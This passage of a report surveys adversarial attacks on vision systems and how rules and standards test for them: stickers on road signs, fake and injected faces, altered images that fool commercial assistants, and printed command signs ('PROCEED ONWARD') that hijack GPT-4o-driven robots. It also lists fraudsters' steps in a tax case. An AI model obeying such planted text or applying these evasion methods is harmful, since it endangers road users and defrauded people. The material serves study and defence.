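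The comparison with a human driver could bring attacks on cameras into the assessment. If a careful driver would recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it and the car would not, the car falls short of the standard it has to meet. Whether an assessor would raise this depends on another part of the rules, under which regulators will check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions", according to Inside Global Tech. Stickers are foreseeable because vandals do put them on signs, but a manufacturer could more plausibly argue that a sticker designed by computer to defeat one particular network was not reasonably foreseeable.

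The cybersecurity requirements don't settle this. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, from another car security company, describes them as consistent with Regulation 155, which doesn't clearly cover altered signs either. More detail could come from the draft guidance on manufacturers' evidence described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulators planned to refine that guidance for a meeting in September 2026. China's representative told the drafters that China's regulation would add more detailed provisions to the UN template, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A separate UN group also plans to submit a reference document on AI in vehicles in June 2027.

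The binding regulation is also not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The US government has made no commitments. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the template was feasible or conflicted with existing US standards, and how it might affect innovation.

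Manufacturers can use ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary international specification published in December 2024, for the AI part of a safety case. It covers the development and safety assessment of AI components in road vehicles, from choosing training data to monitoring cars in use. It mainly addresses harm from errors, such as a network that performs poorly in low sun, and from faulty hardware. It doesn't prescribe a particular camera attack to test or a maximum error rate. Gupta and Passerone outline datasets, metrics and procedures for a common robustness benchmark for vehicle vision, but only as a direction for future research.

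### Altered scans and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI software for reading medical scans before it goes on sale. For example, a company that has built a network to mark possible tumours on breast X-rays has to show the FDA how well the network performs on scans from patients like those it will serve. An attacker who wanted the network to miss a tumour would have to change the scan that shows it.

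The FDA addressed this threat in draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page document that covers a product's whole life, from design to use. The guidance's cybersecurity section lists threats specific to AI, including poisoned training data, model theft and model evasion, which includes adversarial examples. The FDA asks companies to explain how they have dealt with such threats, but the draft doesn't specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a limit on missed tumours.

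The draft doesn't appear to have become final by late 2026. Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA in 2025* (2025) still called it a draft in December 2025. An undated FDA agenda puts the final version on the "B-list", the lower-priority group of documents the agency plans to publish. The draft is separate from FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is already final and covers updates to AI software that a company plans in advance. Even final guidance contains recommendations, and a company may satisfy the FDA in another way.

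Since 2023, US law has required makers of medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for handling vulnerabilities and to provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance recommends tests for this purpose, including fuzz testing and penetration testing.

Neither fuzz testing nor penetration testing is a substitute for an adversarial attack on the neural network. In fuzz testing, a tester feeds the software malformed or unexpected files to see whether it crashes. An adversarial scan is a valid file that the software processes without crashing, but the answer it returns is wrong. Random changes to the pixels rarely produce such a scan. In a penetration test, a tester tries to break into the product as an intruder would. The tester might replace a patient's scan with an altered one, but the company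 can call the test complete without this step.

Ordinary security measures protect medical scans better than they protect road signs. An attacker usually has to alter a scan after the scanner makes it, which requires access to the hospital's network or the scanner's software. If the scanner signs each image cryptographically, the tumour-detection software can reject any image changed on the way. No equivalent exists for a car, because the attacker changes the scene before the camera records it. A company that makes scan-reading software therefore has a better argument than a carmaker for putting access controls ahead of attack tests, provided its customers use signed images.

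Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. This gives companies little reason to run adversarial tests, because if nobody ran one on the older product, the new one has no score to match.

### Two error rates for fake faces

A well-known way to attack a face recognition system that unlocks a phone or opens a bank account is to show the camera a fake of somebody else's face, such as a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask. This is called a presentation attack. Many products include a detector for such fakes, separate from the network that compares faces. ISO/IEC 30107-3, first published in 2017 and revised in 2023, sets out how to test these detectors.

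The standard's two main measures have unwieldy names. The attack presentation classification error rate, or APCER, is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as genuine. The tester calculates it separately for each type of fake:

APCER = fakes of this type classified as genuine / all fakes of this type presented.

The bona fide presentation classification error rate, or BPCER, is the share of genuine attempts that the detector rejects as fakes:

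BPCER = genuine attempts classified as fakes / all genuine attempts.

Suppose a laboratory tests a bank's app with the three types of fake below. The counts are invented.

| Type of fake | Presented | Accepted as genuine | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Video on a phone screen | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Paper mask | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The laboratory also has volunteers use the app honestly 1,000 times. The detector rejects 25 of those attempts, so the BPCER is 2.5%. Both rates are needed because a detector that rejected everyone would have a perfect APCER of 0% but a BPCER of 100%.

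The figure to report for attacks is 30%, the rate for the worst type. Pooling all the fakes gives 38/500, or 7.6%, but this assumes that an attacker picks a fake at random. An attacker who learns that paper masks work will use them. The pooled figure is also easy to manipulate. If the laboratory showed the app another 1,000 printed photos and 1% of them got through, the pooled rate would fall to 48/1,500, or 3.2%, although the app would be as vulnerable as before and the worst-type rate would still be 30%.

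Reporting results for the worst type of fake doesn't remove the uncertainty of small samples. If a laboratory presents 150 fakes of one type and none gets through, the true share that gets through could still be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent attempts.

A fake that passes the detector must also match the customer's face to open the account. The standard measures how often fakes get through the complete system with the impostor attack presentation accept rate. If 12 of the 100 paper masks passed the detector and matched the right customer, that rate is 12%. Comparing the two rates shows whether a weak detector also makes the whole product weak. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't clearly distinguish between the two kinds of weakness.

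### The standard and the pass marks

ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't set a pass mark. When a vendor advertises a test "to ISO/IEC 30107-3", buyers learn which method a laboratory used, but they still need to know which fakes the laboratory tried and how many got through.

Certification schemes set the limits that the standard leaves out. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for logging in without passwords, runs one for biometric components. An early version of its requirements allowed no more than 20% of attacks to succeed against the complete system, for each of 14 types of fake. The bank's app would pass on paper masks under that limit because only 12% of those attacks succeeded, even though its detector missed 30% of the masks. For the strongest class of face or fingerprint unlocking on Android phones, Google allows no more than 7% of attacks to succeed with any of the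 simpler types of fake. Google and FIDO measure much the same thing but can set different limits without changing the standard.

Face recognition tests also set limits on the attacker. FIDO sorts fakes by how hard they are to make, from a printed photo to a silicone mask. The US laboratory iBeta offers tests at several levels, which differ in the time, skill and money available to the attacker. These limits are similar to a perturbation budget, but in terms a bank can understand. If a laboratory tests only cheap fakes, a pass does not show that the system would stop a criminal who can pay for a realistic mask.

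A product can also pass without being tested against adversarial examples like those at the start of this report. Wearing printed eyeglass frames to pass as another person is a presentation attack, so the standard would allow a laboratory to include the frames as another type of fake. But the frames work best when they are designed against one particular network, so the laboratory would have to make new ones for every product, preferably with access to the model, whereas it can reuse the same photos and masks on different apps.

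### NIST's comparison of 82 detectors

NIST used these error rates in a public comparison of fake-face detectors. The results, published in September 2023, covered 82 algorithms that 45 developers had submitted voluntarily. NIST tested them on nine types of presentation attack, in which people tried either to pass as somebody else, for example with a photo or an elaborate mask, or to avoid recognition by hiding part of the face.

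NIST restricted the comparison to passive, software-only detectors, which examine ordinary photographs or video and require no action from the user. This put all developers on equal terms, but it excluded phones with depth sensors and apps that require users to turn their heads.

No algorithm handled every type of attack well. Some were good at catching two or three types, and only a small share of the developers could credibly claim to detect certain attacks with software alone. An average over the nine types would have hidden much of this. Combining good algorithms worked better than using just one, but it can also mean rejecting more genuine users. If a product rejects a face whenever either of two detectors flags it, and each wrongly rejects 1% of genuine users, the pair may reject up to 2%.

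The comparison was closer to RobustBench than to a certificate, since NIST reported error rates but didn't pass or fail anyone. It improved on a vendor's own test because NIST chose the attacks and developers submitted their software without having seen the test images.

### When the attacker bypasses the camera

The tests described so far cover attacks in which someone shows something to a real camera. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images into the system's data stream instead. For instance, a fraudster can install software that poses as a phone's camera and supplies a computer-generated video of the victim. A detector that looks for paper edges or the glare of a screen may find nothing, because nobody held a photo or screen up to the camera. ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't cover injection attacks, which criminals have already used against remote identity checks.

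In 2024 CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification for testing defences against injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false images or video into a face recognition app. ISO and IEC have been working on an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. The European specification separates the false content from the way the attacker delivers it. For example, a tester might combine four kinds of content, such as a replayed recording or a face swap, with five ways of getting it into the app, such as a virtual camera or a modified phone. A product may stop some of the 20 combinations and let others through.

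Such a test will probably become outdated sooner than a test with masks. A paper mask is the same attack now as it was in 2018, but a software update can open or close a route into an app overnight, and generated videos keep improving. A certificate is therefore of little use unless it states the app version and the date of the test.

Injection also lets attackers use the digital attacks studied in academic research. Unlike the shopper with the mango, a fraudster who supplies the image file can change every pixel. They could start with a convincing fake video and add small changes that make the detector more likely to classify it as genuine. A test using only ordinary fake videos would miss this attack.

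### Why face checks got a test

The table compares the main rules by the five parts of a required test, as applied to an attack on what the camera sees.

| Rule or scheme | Test method | Threat model | Pass mark | Legal duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (cars) | Not for altered scenes | From the manufacturer's risk assessment | Each authority sets its own | Yes, for cybersecurity in general | Before sale |
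| FMVSS 127 (US braking rule) | Yes, but without an attacker | None | No contact | Yes, from September 2029 | NHTSA may test cars after sale |
| UN automated driving rules | No fixed attack test | From the manufacturer's scenarios | As safe as a careful human | Not yet in force | Yes, by an authority or assessor |
| FDA rules and guidance | Not for altered scans | Draft guidance names model evasion | None | Yes, for the security of connected devices | Before sale |
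| Certified face check | Yes | A list of fakes | The scheme sets it | Usually none | Accredited laboratory |

Of the three, face recognition has the most complete test but usually the weakest legal duty. The AI Act doesn't classify a system as high-risk if it only confirms a claimed identity.

A known list of fakes made the test practical. Most attackers use a photo, a screen or a mask, and a laboratory can buy or make all three without seeing the product's code. The standard leaves the list open, so laboratories can add a new type of fake without waiting for the committee to revise the formulas. Attacks on driving systems are more varied. Gupta and Passerone's survey includes shadows, flickering lights, reflective patches that work only under headlights, and printed objects that laser sensors detect as cars.

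It also helped that the detector on every phone does the same job, which is to decide whether a live person is in front of the camera. A car's software, by contrast, has to find pedestrians, follow lanes and read signs, and an attack on one of these tasks may not affect the others. A medical product often has one narrow task, but the task varies between products, so a test for breast X-rays wouldn't suit software that looks for strokes.

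Buyers pressed vendors to test their systems when the law did not. A bank that opens an account for an impostor can lose money directly, so it has reason to ask for a certificate, and a vendor without one may lose the contract. Phone makers that want to use Android have to meet Google's limits. Carmakers and hospitals also buy vision software from suppliers and could make similar demands. But much of the harm from a misread road sign would fall on other road users, who have no contract with the supplier and can't ask to see its test results.

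## Attacks measured on vision systems in commercial use

Outside researchers have attacked several commercial vision products. They changed the answers of online image services in most attempts, and by 2026 they could do the same to some leading AI assistants. Cars on sale have held up better against stickers on road signs, although one model failed every time against two published attacks. Some of the most widely reported attacks, including printed signs carrying commands for robots, targeted research systems built around a commercial model, so their success rates don't measure how often any car or drone on sale would fail.

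### Online image services

An online image service is the easiest product to test. A customer uploads a picture and gets back a list of labels, so an attacker controls every pixel and doesn't need to print the image. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) mentions early black-box attacks on services hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, in which any wrong label counted as a success.

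*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested altered pictures on the image recognition system sold by the company Clarifai. The researchers knew neither its networks nor its training data, so they designed the pictures on other networks and uploaded them. Most of the untargeted pictures, which were meant only to cause a wrong label, fooled Clarifai. The targeted pictures were meant to produce a label the researchers had chosen. Of these, 18% of those designed on several networks at once received a label close to the chosen one, compared with 2% of those designed on a single network. A change that fools several networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. The researchers had to use some judgment in deciding which labels were close, because Clarifai's list of labels differed from theirs.

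In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used Google Cloud Vision's answers to guide an attack on the service. They made small random changes to a picture, recorded how each one affected the score, and combined the results to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. They reported needing 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods and claimed the first targeted attack on a commercial machine learning system. A later version, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), extended the approach to attackers who see only labels, so a service can't stop such attacks just by hiding its scores.

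By 2022 the number of queries an attack needed had fallen to a handful. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) tested an attack on 100 pictures that Google Cloud Vision had labelled correctly. The attack used 20 networks to design the changes, which were limited to 12 brightness steps per pixel. It succeeded on 91% of the pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries each. The paper counted any change in the top label as a success. Google's labels cover broad categories as well as individual species, so a change from "dog" to the name of a breed could count though both are correct. The share of plainly wrong answers may therefore be lower than 91%.

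### AI assistants that describe pictures

Researchers have since tested attacks on commercial vision-language models such as GPT-5, usually by altering a photograph of one scene so that the model describes another. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims in its full title a success rate of over 90% against three OpenAI models. In one of its comparisons, success varied widely by target, from 85% for GPT-4o and 76% for Gemini 2.0 to 17% for Claude 3.5.

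The most detailed recent test is in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026). They altered the first picture in each of 100 pairs so that a model shown it would describe the second. Each colour value could change by up to 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet. Their method, VISTA, covers parts of a picture, asks a model to describe what remains, and concentrates the changes on the areas that most affect the description. It calculates the changes using eight public image networks. One version queries only a free model, while the other queries the model under attack 121 times per picture. The table shows success rates for both versions and three earlier attacks.

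| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best of three transfer versions | None | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| M-Attack | None | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | None | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA, questions to a free model | None | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA, questions to the target | 121 per picture | 97% | 85% | 70% |

A model that resists existing attacks may still fail against later ones. Testing with only the three earlier attacks would have made Claude Sonnet 4.6 look fairly safe. Its result with the new method changed little, from 64% to 60%, when the researchers turned on extended reasoning.

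Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a lenient definition of success, however. They counted an attack as successful if the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the intended picture had a similarity score of at least 0.3 out of 1. People who checked 300 results agreed with the automatic verdict in 93.7% of cases. But when success required all three keywords chosen for the intended picture, the stronger version of VISTA succeeded only 22% of the time on GPT-5, 17% on Gemini and 13% on Claude. An attacker can therefore usually get a roughly similar false description from these models, but usually not one with particular details.

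Querying the target added four to six percentage points to the attack's success rate. With 100 pictures, the margin of error on a rate of 70% is about nine points either way, so part or all of the gain on Claude could be due to chance. Limiting each customer's queries would make little difference to this attack.

*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, reports that ordinary transfer attacks work less well on commercial models than on open ones. Its results for the commercial models therefore come from a stronger setting, with several source networks and randomly varied inputs. Newer models can also be harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered pictures together with their captions and asked small OpenAI models whether the two matched. One published attack succeeded about 69% of the time against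 GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-4.1 Mini, but 33% against GPT-5 Nano and 47% against GPT-5 Mini.

All these tests assume the attacker supplies the whole image. That is realistic for uploaded images, but less so for software agents that operate a computer from screenshots. NVIDIA points out that an attacker may control only part of a screenshot, such as a banner advertisement, and would have to fit the attack into that space.

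### Early tests on cars

An attacker has much less control over what a car's camera sees than over an image uploaded through a form. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first reported successful attack on a commercial car's sign reader. The researchers printed altered speed limit signs without access to the car's model, and report that the signs fooled the car consistently in real driving conditions.

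In 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, put small stickers on the road surface and got a Tesla on Autopilot to steer towards the opposite lane. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern, because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes. In 2020, the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. Teslas from 2016 with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to accelerate the cars. Mobileye replied that a person could misread the sign too, and that the system was meant to assist a driver.

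Tesla and Mobileye both responded by shifting attention from the model to the system around it. Tesla's reply is reasonable for a car with an attentive driver but does not reassure us about a driverless car. Mobileye's reply raises a fair question about whether the taped sign was an adversarial example if people could misread it too.

### Four cars and thirty attacks

These early results covered one make or supplier at a time. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) examined whether published attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the model years 2023 and 2024. Their agreement with the manufacturers keeps the names secret, but the four come from a list of five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

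The attacks were stickers meant to make a car miss a sign. The researchers chose RP₂, SIB and FTE, the three published methods that had already transferred from one academic model to another in physical tests. Nobody had released the code, so they rebuilt all three. They designed the stickers using two public object detectors, without access to the cars' software.

One car reads only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one reads both. With three methods and two detectors, these five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The researchers tried each three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

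The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transferring the same attacks between academic models.

The ranking of the attacks also changed. FTE had the highest success rate in the original papers, 89.8%, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four cars here. The two successes came from RP₂ and SIB, whose original rates were 18.9% and 46.1%. Both were against stop signs, on the car that reads both kinds of sign. A manufacturer couldn't have predicted from the published rates which sticker would fool its car.

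With only three runs per combination, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent runs. The overall pattern is more reliable, because 84 of the 90 runs failed.

Wang and colleagues write that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this estimate is too high. They counted the sales of all five candidate brands, although they tested only four, and treated one model as representative of everything a brand sells. Leaving out the untested brand lowers the share to between roughly 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it is.

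### How a car's memory defeats a sticker

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they pass its position, which helps to explain the failures. They displayed a sign in front of each of four parked cars for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

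A sticker that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment during the approach, because one correct reading is enough for the car to remember the sign. Suppose the approach contains m moments at which the car could store the sign, and the sticker fools the detector at each with probability x. If the moments are independent, the sticker hides the sign from the car with probability

xᵐ.

The opposite attack is a poster that makes the car see a sign where there is none. It has to work only once, so it succeeds with probability

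1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 50% and m = 5, the sticker succeeds 3% of the time and the poster 97%. Averaging over single video frames would give 50% for both.

The researchers re-scored the attacks with a version of this formula, using new measurements on academic models at up to 30 metres. In white-box tests, RP₂ fooled the detector in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10% of those from 5 to 10 metres away. The low rate at that distance helped reduce its estimated success against a car with memory to 6.6%. SIB's success rate fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. In transfer tests on six other models, the average for the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, much closer to the results on the roof. SIB's fake-sign version scored 64.2% in transfer tests on the same basis.

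Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six stickers the researchers tried, while the car that failed had it. The formula also treats the moments as independent, but a sticker that suits a particular detector may work at every distance, as the two successful ones apparently did.

The slow speed of the test probably made the attacks less effective. If a car can read a sign from 40 metres away and needs one second to store it, it has about 18 chances to do so at 5 mph but only three at 30 mph. A sticker that works 80% of the time at each chance would hide the sign in 2% of approaches at 5 mph and 51% at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues kept to the car park's speed limit for safety, so the attacks might work better on a real road.

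They also didn't test fake signs on the four cars, although their own analysis suggests that fake signs are the greater danger. Altered signs that a car misreads, like McAfee's, are a separate case, where the outcome depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or replaces it with a later one.

### Stripes that change the distance

Some vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The same object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the shift is larger for near objects. The software finds matching points and calculates

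distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / shift.

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a van 12 metres away shifts by 10 pixels between the two images. If the van has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match a stripe with its neighbour. It then calculates a shift of 15 pixels and a distance of 8 metres, or a shift of 5 pixels and a distance of 24 metres.

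The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announced a study in September, ahead of a November security conference, of how visual patterns can make self-driving systems misjudge distance. Researchers projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and all had the same weakness. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, notes that an ordinary fence can cause the error without any attacker.

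The announcement names no manufacturer and gives no success rate. It is good evidence of a common flaw in stereo vision, but it doesn't show how often a car on sale would brake for a striped van. Many cars also have radar or other sensors that might contradict the cameras.

Earlier work suggests that not every repeated pattern causes a large error. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that the system estimated 7.1 metres for a patch with a simply repeated pattern 7 metres away. The researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure to get a large error. The Florida team found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough, so the result may depend on the spacing, the position and the matching software.

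Attackers can also interfere with the light that reaches the cameras. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes how two light sources 9 metres away created a false object close to a stereo camera. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers placed a scratched glass cover over one of the two lenses of a commercial stereo camera, the Intel RealSense. Part of the scene then appeared as a false surface much nearer to the camera. The scratch attack requires touching the camera, which is easier with a delivery robot on a pavement than with a car in a locked garage.

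### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models can read, which allows a much simpler attack. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) printed short commands on signs and placed them where a robot's camera would see them. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

The attacker in this study can't see the model's parameters but can query the same model beforehand and knows the standing instructions that the robot's designer gave it. A second language model proposes phrases for the sign, and a search program then adjusts the sign's colours. The program looks for one sign that works on many views of a scene, because an attacker can't know which frame the robot will analyse.

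The researchers tested GPT-4o, a commercial product from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a free model. The four systems that used the models were all for research. One chose a landing place for a simulated drone. CloudTrack searches a drone's video for a particular vehicle, and DriveLM answers questions about a road scene and picks a driving action. The fourth was a small robot car in a corridor. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three tasks, the researchers used pictures that they had not used to design the signs.

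| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| DriveLM | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The columns without a sign show that InternVL often made the dangerous choice on its own. In the DriveLM test, the sign added only 18 percentage points to its errors. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but far more with one, which the researchers attribute to its better reading of text. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack with signs.

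The wording of a sign mattered more than its colours. In the landing test on GPT-4o, a sign with poorly chosen words and optimised colours succeeded about 6% of the time. Well-chosen words succeeded 26% of the time in plain colours and 73% in optimised colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM. In the corridor, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the car might collide if it moved forward, but also listed the sign "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think that moving forward was safe.

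Press coverage made the result sound closer to commercial use than it was. The Decoder titled its article *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, but the only physical vehicle in the study was the small robot. The article also repeated the 95.5% success rate for CloudTrack from the paper's introduction, although the paper's detailed results for that task don't go above 92.5%. The study is evidence about GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models, in roles that the researchers built for it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI-driven robots, lists similar attacks that researchers tried in simulation, in staged scenes or on real robots in tests.

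Nevertheless, a developer who plans to put such a model in a vehicle should take the attack seriously, because the usual robustness scores cover it no better than they cover stickers. The sign uses readable text rather than a hidden pattern, and a bystander knows that the robot shouldn't obey it. The developer could remove all text from the picture before the model processes it, but the vehicle would then miss the handwritten sign of a road worker directing traffic. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in context, which is much harder to test than whether it can find a stop sign.

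### Why known faults stay in products

Many products share parts. *Fooling Vision and Language Models* found that attacks transferred well between two question-answering models and attributes this to the image network both used, ResNet-152. The attacks on GPT-5, Gemini and Claude started from public networks such as CLIP and SigLIP, which an attacker can practise on for free. The providers don't publish enough about their own image networks for outsiders to confirm that they share an origin with the public ones, and separately trained networks can share weaknesses too.

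Vision models can differ widely in how well they resist the same attack. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks tried to make a model give the description of a different, randomly chosen picture. They succeeded more than 45% of the time against the open model Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger attack budgets, but about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. A developer choosing between free models could avoid much of this weakness, at least against the same attack, but would need comparable test results for each model.

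Hardware slows down repairs. McAfee found that a newer Mobileye camera wasn't fooled by the tape in a limited test, but that didn't help people whose cars had the old one. One of the four systems Wang and colleagues tested was easier to fool than academic models, possibly because new models take a long time to reach cars, though this is a guess because they couldn't inspect the software. Providers of online services can replace a model overnight, but customers then have to rely on the new one even if nobody outside the company has measured its resistance to attacks.

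No rule requires a company to repeat an attack test after it learns of a fault, and most vision products didn't have to be tested in the first place. Carmakers can't easily argue that testing takes too long, since Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs three times each. Rebuilding the attacks took more effort because the original teams hadn't released their code. A manufacturer would face the same obstacle unless researchers shared their stickers with it.

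Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars of the results and agreed with them to keep the exact models secret, so owners of the five candidate models can't find out whether theirs is the one that missed the stop signs. The paper reports no repair, even for that car. OpenAI has been more open about attacks that use signs or other text to give a model orders. The Decoder reports that the company acknowledged in December 2025 that it can probably never rule out such attacks completely, since language models can't reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious ones.

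## Recorded misuse and the case that real attackers use simpler means

The best-documented cases of criminals fooling vision systems involve simple tricks such as animated photos, printed masks and blurred logos. None of the cases below includes evidence that the attacker computed an alteration to fool a particular network, as researchers do.

### Tax invoices and a phone that skipped its camera

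The best-known case is a tax fraud that began in 2018 and ended with a prosecution in Shanghai. According to ID Tech Wire, two fraudsters bought pictures of other people's faces on the black market and set up a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. The tax authority's platform used face recognition to verify its users, and the pair got past it in three steps:

1. They put high-resolution photos through a widely available app that turns photos into videos.
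2. The app made the faces nod, blink and open their mouths, as Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* describes, presumably to convince the system that a live person was present.
3. They obtained a phone that could bypass its own camera and fed the videos into the check, according to Vumetric's *Pair accused of turning photos into vids to crack tax dept* (2021).

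This was an injection attack with off-the-shelf tools. The app would have animated any photo the same way, whichever network the tax authority used. But AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the case under "Adversarial Example". That label doesn't fit this report's definition, because a good fake video might have fooled a person too.

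MITRE (2023), a US research organisation that runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, puts the losses at over $77 million, but South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives US$76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices. The fraudsters' profit and the tax lost could each have been much smaller than the invoices' face value.

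### Masks at work and altered adverts

Local government employees in the Chinese city of Wenzhou fooled a facial recognition attendance system by wearing printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them. Surveillance cameras recorded them, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). This was a simple presentation attack, which a laboratory that tests face recognition with paper masks would have tried.

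Some newer entries in the ATLAS catalogue record demonstrations rather than crimes. In an ATLAS case that SecurityBrief reported on in December 2025, the red team of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, used a deepfake and a virtual camera to defeat an identity check in a test, much as in the tax fraud. Anyone who counts ATLAS entries to estimate how often criminals attack vision systems will therefore include some demonstrations.

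Illicit advertising is the closest match to adversarial examples in criminal use. In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan and colleagues searched about four million images from social media and found more than 4,000 pornographic adverts altered to get past filters for explicit content. The alterations included visible noise and distortion, but people could still tell what the picture showed. These adverts therefore meet the definition of an adversarial example, although their makers didn't need to hide the changes or calculate them from a network's gradients. An advertiser can upload several versions and keep the one that stays online.

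### Phishing pages with blurred logos

The most detailed evidence on attackers' methods comes from phishing, in which criminals copy a well-known website to steal passwords. Some security companies use computer vision to catch these copies. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one commercial detector works. It compares a page with stored pages from known brands and calculates a confidence score for whether the page imitates one of them. It blocks pages with high scores, lets through pages with low scores, and queues those in between for human analysts.

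Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, examined pages of this uncertain kind from a security company's detector, which had produced about 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers then looked more closely at a small subset of the others for signs of deliberate evasion. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which reproduces MITRE's record of the case, lists the tricks they found:

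| Trick | Times observed |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Company name missing | 16 |
| Logo missing | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login area | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, but the project page for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* provides screenshots of 100 pages, so some pages probably combined several tricks. A phisher can carry out all of these tricks in an ordinary image editor, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that such techniques have been known for decades.

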